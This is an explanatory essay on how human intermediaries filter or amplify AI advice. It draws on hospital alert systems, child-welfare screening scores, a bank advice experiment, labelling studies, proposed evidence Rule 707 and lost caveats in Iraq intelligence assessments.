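Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, places two nurses between its warning system and the physician. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor calculates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die there or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The programme does not show ward staff the results. When the risk over the next 12 hours reaches 8%, a specially trained nurse at another site reviews the chart and contacts a rapid response nurse on the ward. That nurse carries out a structured assessment and contacts the physician, who can start a rescue protocol, which may include a move to intensive care, or ask for an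 urgent palliative care consultation. Kaiser Permanente (2020) describes the remote nurses as curating the alerts to spare bedside staff unnecessary interruptions.

The model issues about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or ten a day in a hospital with 350. Its alert threshold is only 8%, so a patient who just reaches it has about an 11-in-12 chance of not deteriorating in the next 12 hours. Checking on that patient may still be sound advice, which makes it hard to say which alerts are false alarms. The model also identifies only 49% of the patients who do deteriorate, so nurses who wait for its alerts will miss the others.

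Escobar (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied 19 Kaiser hospitals that adopted the programme one after another between August 2016 and February 2019. Escobar compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold while the programme was running with 28,462 in which a patient reached it without the programme. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients in the programme had died, compared with 20.4% of the others. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Escobar estimates that this amounted to about 520 fewer deaths a year.

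That is a large benefit, but it can only be credited to the whole programme, because the comparison included no hospitals that had the model without the remote nurses. The participating hospitals also had round-the-clock rapid response nurses with no regular patients, standard procedures for rescue and palliative care, and training for clinical staff. Escobar found no differences in vital-sign measurements or treatments that would explain the lower mortality, and could not rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture. In a smaller randomised trial that Escobar discusses, showing clinicians another system's alerts shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths. The contrast suggests that what people do after an alert matters a great deal, but it does not show how much of that effect comes from screening the alerts.

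In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), Elven Mitchell, a rapid response nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts a central monitoring team passes on are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate each one. The estimate is one nurse's impression, and Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and monitors them continuously.

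#### UCHealth's change of plan

UCHealth, a hospital system in Colorado, is a closer test of the relay itself because it moved its alerts from one group of staff to another. The Colorado Sun reported in 2023 that a three-month pilot had sent sepsis alerts to the nurses and doctors at the bedside, who caught no more cases than before and no earlier. Staff explained they were fully occupied with patients who were already sick. Some nurses were so busy that they wrote vital signs on their arms and entered them at the end of the shift, which set off a burst of late alerts.

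Making the model less sensitive would have caused it to miss more cases, so UCHealth instead sent its alerts to intensive-care nurses in an office building in Aurora, each of whom watches as many as 500 patients. UCHealth explicitly lets these nurses decide whether an alert needs action before they contact anyone, which the Duke protocol did not. To decide, they can open the patient's chart and look into the room through a camera.

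The hospital system says it now identifies sepsis more than two hours sooner, and estimates that the sepsis alerts save 375 lives a year. These are its own figures, and any before-and-after comparison would also reflect the cameras, the extra staff and changes to the software. The move gave the relays both more time and a view of the room, so its results don't show whether bedside staff had been missing cases for lack of time, as the laundering view would suggest, or for lack of evidence.

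More accurate alerts can also keep staff from ignoring them, and they leave fewer false alarms for a relay to filter out. The AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that clinicians at five hospitals using a sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins University evaluated nearly 90% of almost 32,000 alerts and confirmed 38% as sepsis. That is nearly twice the confirmation rate of Duke's red cards, although the two hospital groups may have counted sepsis differently. Some tools' alerts are not worth relaying at all. UC Davis Health in California dropped a chest-worn sensor after trying it for about a year because its alerts had no clear advantage over the existing monitors. A nurse there told Scientific American that staff were noticing trouble in the sickest patients well before the device raised an alert.

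### What newer trials add

Most hospital studies, including many newer ones, test the model, the relay and the response protocol together. In a year-long trial with more than 60,000 patients, an early-warning system called CONCERN reduced the risk of death by over 35%, according to Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. CONCERN analyses patterns in what nurses write in patients' records, so its score partly reflects the nurses' own unease. A nurse who agrees with an alert may therefore be agreeing with a colleague from the previous shift, rather than confirming the alert independently.

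The Canadian system CHARTwatch gave risk information to bedside nurses and to charge nurses, who run a ward's shift, to use when monitoring and assigning patients. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study that compared general medicine wards before and after the system was introduced, and with wards that had no alerts. Here too, the alerts came with a special care pathway for high-risk patients.

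In another recent randomised trial, an AI tool gave physicians feedback directly, without a relay, on whether they had followed the required procedures for sepsis. Clinical Trials Arena reported that compliance reached 82.9%, against 70.1% in the control group. Admissions to intensive care and deaths within 30 days did not change significantly, though a trial with 301 patients could easily miss a modest effect on deaths. The trial shows that physicians will accept some kinds of AI feedback without a nurse to deliver it, but feedback on past cases is easier to accept than an interruption during a shift.

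A stronger design compares patients who score just above an alert threshold with patients just below it, who should otherwise be very similar. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this design on four general medicine wards of one academic hospital. The design largely removes the concern in Escobar that broad cultural change could explain the results. It does not separate the relay's effect from that of the rest of the intervention, because patients above the threshold get both the alert and the staff's response.

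### Correct warnings that went unheeded

Staff who stop wrong advice may also stop sound advice. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested this in a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency call centre, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Software listened to calls and calculated, second by second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. The dispatchers, 70% of them nurses and the rest paramedics, could ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle carrying a physician. They made that decision themselves, so they were users of the model more than relays, but the trial shows what happens at the first step of a relay, where a person decides whether a machine's warning should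 go any further.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when the model's alert was on screen and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance. With or without the alert, they took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, some 20 seconds longer than the model.

In 22 calls, the dispatcher had a correct alert on the screen and still did not recognise the arrest. If the alerts had made no difference, dispatchers would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests, the same share as in the control group. So the alerts may have led dispatchers to recognise about 8 of the 30 arrests they would otherwise have missed, a switch fraction of roughly 27%. With so few calls, the true figure could be zero or well over half.

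The dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts. Only 17.8% were for real cardiac arrests, close to the figure at Duke, and the tool gave no explanation for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out. But obeying every alert would have caught 54 more arrests across the two groups. It would also have required 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That would have raised the number of ambulances sent by 2.7%, which seems acceptable for a condition in which early resuscitation can decide survival. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the dispatchers should have had more training and that the model should raise fewer false alarms.

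The trial provides little evidence on how well dispatchers stopped wrong alerts, because the researchers excluded false alarms from the main analysis after randomisation. They report that 1,519 of 4,283 false alarms led to less than a full emergency response. The other 2,764 received a full response, perhaps because many of those patients were gravely ill for other reasons. Dispatchers never saw about half of the false alarms, so comparing responses to the alerts they saw and those they didn't would show whether false alerts misled them, but the article gives only the combined total.

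### Call screeners and faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced much better evidence on individual cases. When someone phones the county about possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to order an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners a tool that uses administrative records to rate each case from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be removed from home or reported again. Screeners still make the decision on most calls, but if the model's rating for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in" and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to turn it away.

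The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, often entering a zero where the records held another value. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those screeners had seen. An ethics board would probably not let researchers deliberately give child-protection staff false risk scores, so the fault gave them a rare chance to study how professionals treat wrong advice in real cases.

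The screeners paid attention to the tool but did not always follow it. Among cases whose recalculated score put them in the mandatory group, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory on screen, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

By the measures used for relays, screeners caught 43% of mistaken labels. They turned away 34% of all labelled cases, so they could tell mistaken labels from correct ones, but not by much. This result is less worrying because many of the faulty scores were close to the right ones, so some of the mistaken labels were only just mistaken. Turning away a correctly labelled case is also not always an error, since the screener has to consider what the caller said, recent investigations and the county's resources as well.

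Screeners did far better with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underrated group and 15% of the others. Screeners were much less reliable with scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. Perhaps it is easier to notice something alarming that isn't reflected in the score than to be sure that nothing is wrong.

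"Wrong" in this study means different from the recalculated score, which is only a prediction. The social workers' decisions are a useful second check, but they are human judgements and do not prove that a child was in danger.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners succeeded because they had heard the call, could look up the correct entries in the records the tool had misread, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well, particularly if relying on a tool weakens the habit of checking. The Duke nurses had the chart but had not seen the patient, and their protocol required them to phone regardless. In Allegheny, anyone who opened the file could also see that the zero was wrong, but a mistaken judgement that fits everything in the file would be much harder to catch.

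The tool showed a score without reasons. The researchers point out that a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have reassured screeners so much that they stopped looking at the original data. With newer AI systems that write out their reasons, a relay who receives a fluent summary of the evidence may likewise see less need to open the file.

### A flag that became an order

Scientific American describes a case in which a relay made an AI alert more forceful. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for possible sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to put her in a room immediately, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

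Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not working well enough, and Hart warned that the routine large dose of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and told Hart to give the fluid anyway, but Hart refused. A physician who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

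The flag indicated only that the patient might have sepsis. By the time it reached Hart, it had become an order to give the patient a particular treatment, backed by the hospital's protocol and the charge nurse's rank. Nobody concealed the AI's role, and the charge nurse cited it as the main argument for the order. But the alert had gained authority without anyone checking it against the patient's condition, which meets the definition of laundering.

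Rank may explain much of the difference from Duke. The nurses there phoned people senior to them, who could dismiss a warning by saying they were not worried. Hart had to defy a superior to dismiss one. A wrong warning is probably harder to stop on its way down a hierarchy than on its way up, even when the person at the bottom has the best evidence. Hart had that evidence because he had examined the patient, much as the Allegheny screeners had heard the call.

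This is one nurse's account, and the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. Reporters are also more likely to hear about a nurse who refused a dangerous order than about one who carried it out, so the story is not evidence of how often either happens.

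## Whether people follow AI advice more when a person delivers it

The charge nurse who ordered the fluids outranked Hart, so we can't tell from that case how much authority a human messenger adds without rank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) describe a nearly ideal experiment for measuring this, run with customers of one of Germany's largest savings banks. One group received advice from an AI, another from a banker who had openly worked with the AI, and a third from a banker whose use of the AI the researchers hid.

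### The savings-bank experiment

The bank was considering whether to let customers invest in personal loans to strangers. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, using seven facts about each loan, such as the interest rate and the borrower's income. The network's predictions were correct for 73% of loans outside its training data. The estimated chance of default determined a risk rating on a seven-step scale and a recommendation to invest or not.

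#### What the bankers did to the advice

In a September 2021 study, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans drawn at random from a set of 24. They first gave their own risk rating and recommendation, then saw the AI's risk rating and could revise their answers. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that the bankers would have to think about the rating instead of copying an answer. Each banker earned ten euros for a correct recommendation if the researchers selected it for payment. The bankers saw the same seven facts as the AI, so they could add experience but no extra information about the borrowers.

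The bankers moved towards the AI's view but did not always adopt it. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of the 270 assessments. They were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI, which could easily be due to chance.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how well the bankers filtered the AI's advice. A loan either defaults or doesn't, so whenever a banker and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. In every 100 recommendations, the bankers therefore corrected some 13 or 14 of the AI's mistakes and replaced 16 or 17 sound recommendations with wrong ones. If the AI was wrong about 30 times in 100, as it was on the loans that customers later saw, the bankers' catch rate was around 45% and their wrongful blocking rate around 24%. The catch rate is similar to that of the Allegheny call screeners for mistaken labels. Although the wrongful blocking rate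 was lower than the catch rate, it applied to a larger number of recommendations, so the bankers' changes brought no overall improvement.

#### What the customers did

In October and November 2021, research assistants approached customers at two branches and showed them ten of the loans. For each loan, a customer had €100 to invest or keep, and would lose all of it if they invested and the borrower defaulted. Customers decided on all ten loans without advice, then received advice and decided again. At least one customer in ten would win the actual payoff from one randomly chosen decision. Yang and colleagues excluded seven people who gave the same answer throughout. Of the remaining 130, 45 received advice from the AI, 42 received advice from a banker and the AI, and 43 received advice they thought came from a banker working alone.

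The bank did not want customers to discover that others in the same group had received different advice. The researchers therefore used the bankers' most common answer for each loan and told customers that it came from one banker. This answer differed from the AI's advice on six loans, but the recommendation itself differed on only two. Both sets of recommendations were right for seven loans out of ten, so the bankers' most common answer fixed one of the AI's mistakes and introduced another.

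On the four loans for which both groups received identical advice, the decisions of customers advised by a banker and the AI matched the advice in 65.5% of cases before they received it and 79.2% afterwards, a rise of almost 14 points. Among customers advised by the AI alone, agreement barely changed, from 68.9% to 68.3%.

Yang and colleagues also analysed all ten loans, adjusting for customers' first decisions, their age and differences in the advice. In this analysis, the banker's involvement raised the rate at which customers followed the advice by 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 25). The rate was a further 5.4 points higher among customers who did not know about the AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

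The customers read the advice on a screen, after a paragraph describing its source and with no banker present, so the experiment measured the effect of knowing that a banker had been involved. A banker advising them in person could have answered questions and watched them decide, which might have added authority. But customers might also have become suspicious if they felt the banker was selling something.

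#### Comfort or accuracy

Customers might follow a banker because they expect better advice or because they feel better about taking it. To tell these apart, Yang and colleagues used a theory of persuasion called the elaboration likelihood model. In this model, people can be persuaded by weighing a message's content and quality, or by responding to cues such as who is speaking. They rely more on such cues when they are uncertain.

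The researchers concluded that the banker served mainly as a reassuring cue, because customers followed the advice no less when they thought the banker had worked alone. If they had valued the combination of human and machine, they should have followed it less. The banker's effect was also larger for risky loans (21 points) than for safer ones (9 points). The 9-point effect was not significantly different from zero, but with so few customers, the two effects may not differ.

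In 2024 Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison online with the same ten loans and 87 German-speaking participants. Everyone received the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. Final decisions matched the advice in 71% of cases when a banker had worked with the AI and in 65% when the AI had worked alone. After adjustment, the difference was 7.1 points.

Before they learned who their adviser was, these participants guessed, on average, that a banker would be 65% accurate, an AI 69%, and a banker with an AI 76%. Taking these guesses into account hardly changed the effect. Participants tended to follow the advice more when they had more "emotional trust" in the adviser, measured by how comfortable and content they felt about relying on it. The banker's involvement increased this trust among participants who were unsure of their own decisions.

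The evidence that emotional trust explains the banker's effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Including emotional trust in the analysis reduced the effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, so most of it remained unexplained. Participants also rated their trust after making their final decisions, and having just followed an adviser may have led them to report more comfort with that adviser. Still, participants followed the banker more even though both groups had heard the same accuracy figure.

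#### How far the result reaches

In the branches, customers in both banker groups read that the bankers' commission gave them no incentive to mislead, while customers in the AI-only group read nothing about incentives. That reassurance may account for some of the 15.5 points. The online descriptions left it out, and the effect there was about half as large, at 7 points. The samples were too small to show that the two effects differ, but 7 points is probably the safer estimate of what a human source adds by itself.

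Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' final payoffs were 45% higher with the banker than with the AI alone. They used a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to avoiding a total loss. Across all three groups, the average decision was worth €115 before the advice and €111 after it. The estimated gain therefore probably comes more from fewer total losses than from higher average returns.

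More importantly, the paper does not report separately how often customers followed right and wrong advice. Most of the advice was right, so extra trust in it could be useful, but Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust would harm customers if the advice were poor. The bankers did assess the loans, so they did not launder the AI's advice in the strict sense. But their work had not made the advice more accurate, and customers still gave it extra weight. This fits the laundering view better than the filtering view, although a proper test would need another group whose banker had forwarded the AI's advice without reading it.

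### When only the label changes

Many other experiments leave out the relay and change only who is named as the adviser. They help predict when naming a person will matter, but they can't show how people respond when a person openly passes on AI advice.

The early results conflict. In 2009, Önkal and colleagues found that people forecasting share prices gave less weight to advice labelled as coming from a statistical method than to the same advice labelled as coming from a human expert. Ten years later, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people making numerical estimates gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. One likely reason for the difference is that Önkal's participants compared the machine with an expert, while Logg's often compared it with other ordinary people.

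The task also matters. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) gave online participants identical advice beside an icon of either a person or a computer, and told everyone that the adviser was 80% accurate. Participants answered on a sliding scale before and after seeing the advice, and the researchers counted how often participants changed their answer at all.

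| Task | Who participants expected to do better | Changed their answer with human label | Changed their answer with AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Recognising a city in a photo | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Guessing income from census data | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Spotting sarcasm | People | 39.8% | 34.0% |

Labelling advice as human reduced its use by about six points where participants expected a machine to do better, and raised it by about as much for sarcasm. The label mainly affected whether participants used the advice. When they did use it, they moved about equally far towards it under either label.

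Professionals may care less about the label. Vodrahalli and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 37 dermatologists, who had to decide from a photograph whether to biopsy a patch of skin. They changed their answers 29.7% of the time when the advice was labelled as AI and 29.8% when it was labelled as human. In a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses from chest X-rays worse whether it carried a human or an AI label, although the radiologists among them rated the AI-labelled advice as lower in quality. Both results suggest that physicians' stated opinions of AI poorly predict how much it will influence them.

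However, the human adviser in the dermatology experiment was a stranger. Vodrahalli and colleagues point out that doctors usually get advice from colleagues they know and trust. A minister has the same relationship with a longtime briefer, so experiments with anonymous advisers may underestimate how much a real relay adds to the influence of AI advice.

A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* offers a possible explanation for the conflict. People generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they judged it as bystanders. For example, people rated health plans from an AI as highly as those from a human adviser but were less willing to adopt the AI's plans. The preference for humans was also weaker when the decision seemed remote, such as when it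 had little to do with the person making it.

This would explain why a human label did little in an experiment on political opinions. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the argument to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. Reading it raised support for the policy by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, and the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more). Gallegos and colleagues suggest that arguments built on facts and logic may persuade people regardless of who they think wrote them. The researchers chose topics on which few people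 had firm views, which made participants unusually easy to persuade.

Advice to be dishonest is an exception to the meta-analysis, because its source made no difference even though people acted on it for money. Participants in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. Honest reports would average 3.5. Participants reported an average of 3.98 without advice, 4.59 after AI-written advice to lie, and 4.58 after human-written advice to lie. Advice to be honest had no effect from either source. Participants also held AI and human advisers about equally responsible for what they reported. An AI seems to be as good an excuse as a person for someone who already has a reason to lie, so having a person relay the AI's advice would add little.

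Putting a human name on AI advice is most likely to make people follow it when they must act under uncertainty and see that person as an expert. It can make them less likely to follow it when the person seems to have no special expertise and the task seems better suited to a machine. It makes little difference when the message is well argued or when the advice recommends what the reader already wanted to do.

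The minister deciding on the embassy staff has to act, faces great uncertainty and knows the briefer, all of which suggests that the briefer would add authority to the advice. But the minister might also believe that an AI system can weigh several thousand reports better than any person. In that case, knowing that the judgement came from an AI could make it more persuasive, so a relay who wants to be believed may sometimes prefer to mention the AI.

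### Whether disclosure removes the added authority

Naming the AI, a possible remedy for laundering, left most of the banker's added influence in place at the savings bank. Customers who knew about the AI still followed the banker's version far more often than the AI's own advice. The point estimates suggest that the banker increased following by about 21 points when the AI was hidden and 15.5 when it was disclosed, so disclosure removed roughly a quarter of the increase. But the effect of disclosure is uncertain, and it could have reduced following by as much as 13 points or increased it by about 2.

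Experiments with written messages have also found little effect. Gallegos and colleagues found that messages labeled as AI-written were almost exactly as persuasive as messages with no label. In the group without a label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, participants who did not know the source guessed it correctly half the time, no better than chance. Those who learned that an AI had written the advice to lie reported an average of 4.61, almost the same as the 4.59 reported by those who did not know.

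Other researchers have found that an AI label reduces persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found arguments much less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written, especially if the alternative was a human expert. In another, people disliked AI-written vaccine messages once they knew the source. However, in a third study, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. An organisation that checked its disclosure policy by asking staff what they thought of AI could therefore conclude that the policy was working when it had not changed their decisions.

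The average result may not apply to ministers. Older participants in the Gallegos experiment responded about three points less to messages labeled as AI than to messages labeled as human. In an exercise, senior British officials scrutinized AI-derived intelligence unusually closely. People whose work involves questioning sources may make more use of a label than people answering a survey.

The effect of disclosure also depends on what the relay discloses. In the lie-detection experiment, participants relied less on poor advisers once they knew how good each adviser was, which people can't learn from the label "AI" alone. The savings bank's customers were told that the AI had identified 70% of the borrowers who defaulted, but that figure doesn't show how often it wrongly flagged borrowers who paid in full.

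The customers also read that the banker could add personal expertise to the AI's information to make the assessment more accurate. The bankers had already finished their work by then, and it had not made the recommendations more accurate. The disclosure named the AI but also gave customers a reason to trust the banker. Including the bankers' results would have made the notice more informative. An experiment with such a notice could test whether people still prefer a banker's version when they know that the banker's changes have not improved the advice. If they do, naming the AI will not be enough, and an organisation worried about bad advice would need to improve its checking of that advice.

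### Witnesses who repeat a machine's conclusions

US courts have something close to a rule against laundering conclusions through expert witnesses. Under Rule 703 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert may base an opinion on material that a jury could not otherwise hear if experts in the field reasonably rely on such material, as when a doctor relies on a colleague's test results. But judges require the expert to apply independent judgement rather than merely pass on someone else's conclusions. Otherwise, a jury could hear an untested claim backed by the expert's credentials, and the other side would have no chance to question whoever made it.

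The Supreme Court made that rule stricter for criminal trials in *Smith v. Arizona* in 2024. The analyst who had tested suspected drugs no longer worked at the state's laboratory, so prosecutors called another analyst, who used the first one's notes to identify the substances. The court held that if an expert's opinion is useful only if an absent analyst's statements are true, the expert is presenting those statements as true, even if the opinion is called independent. The defendant may then have a constitutional right to question the absent analyst.

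The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people said outside court, and the usual remedy is to bring in the speaker for cross-examination. AI output is harder to fit into this framework because a lawyer can't question an AI system in court. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output. The committee considers AI output more like expert opinion, which Rule 702 admits only if the expert has enough data and reliably applies reliable methods. An expert who relies on an AI system must already meet those standards.

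The gap concerns witnesses who are not experts. The committee gives the example of someone who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Such a witness relays the AI's claim without being able to filter it, and the jury may give the claim extra weight because it comes from an officer.

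The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. Under the version it published in August 2025, "machine-generated" evidence presented without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standards if those standards would apply to a human witness giving the same opinion. The committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports that it received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department believed Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative future need. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that courts were already receiving AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases.

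In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to refer to artificial intelligence instead. Anyone presenting AI evidence would have to notify the other side and ordinarily have an expert explain how the system had reliably produced the result. Courts could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances. Some had argued for an expert in every case, and others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough.

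An expert can explain a system's weaknesses and answer questions about them, which someone who only ran the system cannot. But if jurors respond as the bank's customers did, they may also find the AI's conclusion more convincing because an expert presents it. Validation tests would give jurors a better measure of how often the system is right, so there is a case for requiring both expert testimony and test results.

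Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, so a witness could repeat an AI's conclusion only if it met the conditions for admitting hearsay. This would cover the police officer directly. It would not exclude all AI statements, because the hearsay rules contain many exceptions. Bellin thinks those exceptions would be surprisingly good at separating useful AI evidence from the rest, but the committee doubts that rules designed around questioning a speaker suit a machine.

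Rule 707 is not in force and is unlikely to be adopted. In May, the advisory committee did not recommend adopting it. In June, the judiciary's Standing Committee, which oversees the rules, sent it back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer, the law firm that published Williams's article. The advisory committee then scheduled an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by LCJ, a group of companies and defence lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

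## Whether caveats survive the route from intelligence analyst to leader

A leader who reads an intelligence brief can rarely question the people who gathered the evidence, so it matters whether the brief includes their caveats. The fullest record of what happens to caveats involves no AI and comes from American and British assessments of Iraq's weapons before the invasion of March 2003. Analysts, editors, speechwriters and briefers passed claims to one another, and official inquiries later published many of their drafts, faxes and emails, so readers can often find the hand-off at which a caveat disappeared. Governments held those inquiries because the assessments had been badly wrong. Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme. Because the record comes from a known failure, it shows how caveats get lost, but not how often this happens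 in ordinary work.

### From the secret estimate to the public paper

In September 2002, US senators about to vote on war with Iraq asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the country's intelligence agencies. An estimate normally takes months, but the agencies finished this one in about three weeks, on 1 October. Three days later, the CIA published an unclassified white paper with almost the same key judgements. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the two.

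| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess that" Iraq has restarted | Iraq has restarted |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, "although we have little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Aluminium tubes Iraq tried to buy | Most agencies think they are for enriching uranium; the Department of Energy thinks they probably are not | Most specialists think they are for enriching uranium; "some" think they are for conventional weapons |
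| Drones | Probably for biological weapons; Air Force intelligence disagrees | Most analysts think they are probably for biological weapons |
| Delivery of biological weapons | By bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same, "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The official in charge of the 2002 white paper told its drafter in May to avoid the word "we", because nobody had decided whether the paper would carry the intelligence agencies' name. The official described this as a matter of style, and thought the heading "key judgments" showed that everything below it was a judgement. But a 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests". The 2002 editors could have reworded the hedges to avoid "we", but they deleted them instead.

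Dissents were left out for a different reason. Officials told the committee that they do not reveal disagreements between agencies in public documents, because Iraq could have learned which innocent explanation for the tubes sounded believable. That would be a good reason to hide the explanation, but the white paper included it and omitted the fact that the doubters included the government's own nuclear experts.

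Readers of the secret version did not get the full picture either, and some caveats in the body of the estimate were missing from its summary, the key judgements. The "most agencies" it cited included two that intercept communications or take satellite pictures but do not weigh evidence from all sources. The four agencies that do were split evenly on the tubes. The key judgements also stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, though two CIA analysts later said that "we judge" or "we assess" would have been more accurate. A State Department analyst added that many readers get no further than the key judgements.

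Senator John D. Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said the changes "broke all in one direction", towards a more dangerous Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. Deleting hedges from a list of alarming claims would have that effect whatever the editors intended, so the pattern is weak evidence of a motive. The added words about the US homeland are harder to explain as stylistic edits. A committee aide told the newspaper that neither George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, nor the official who oversaw the estimate knew who had inserted them.

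The wording also suggests that caveats are more likely to survive when they are part of the claim itself, as "probably" was in the sentences about the stockpile and the drones. The Air Force's footnote and the clause about having little specific information were separate from the claims they qualified, and neither survived.

#### The 45-minute claim

The British government had published its own dossier on 24 September 2002, which claimed that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The original intelligence was vague, and British analysts thought it referred to battlefield munitions rather than long-range missiles. The dossier did not mention this, and some newspapers told readers that British bases in Cyprus were 45 minutes from attack.

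Lord Butler's 2004 review concluded that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for British ministers, should not have used the claim without stating what it was thought to refer to. Lack of space is a poor excuse for this omission, since the words "battlefield weapons only" would have been enough. MI6 withdrew the intelligence report behind the claim after the war. Hughes and colleagues recount that Butler also found that several of the committee's key judgements did not reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence.

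A relay can also fail by leaving a leader's own words uncorrected. In his foreword to the dossier, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, found that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt, and that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair so.

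### A claim removed from one speech and used in another

Around the start of 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq up to 500 tonnes of uranium a year. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the claim from early on. In March the US vice president asked his CIA briefer for an update on it. A former ambassador had just returned from Niger. Former officials there had told him they knew of no such sale, although one thought an Iraqi delegation had hoped to discuss uranium in 1999. CIA analysts thought this added little, and the briefer never mentioned the former ambassador's report to the vice president.

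The October estimate included the uranium claim, but the bureau's objection that it was "highly dubious" appeared about 60 pages later, where a reader of the uranium passage would not have seen it. While formatting the document, staff had moved the bureau's comments on the aluminium tubes to an annex and accidentally moved its objection to the uranium claim with them. The bureau's own analysts did not notice the mistake.

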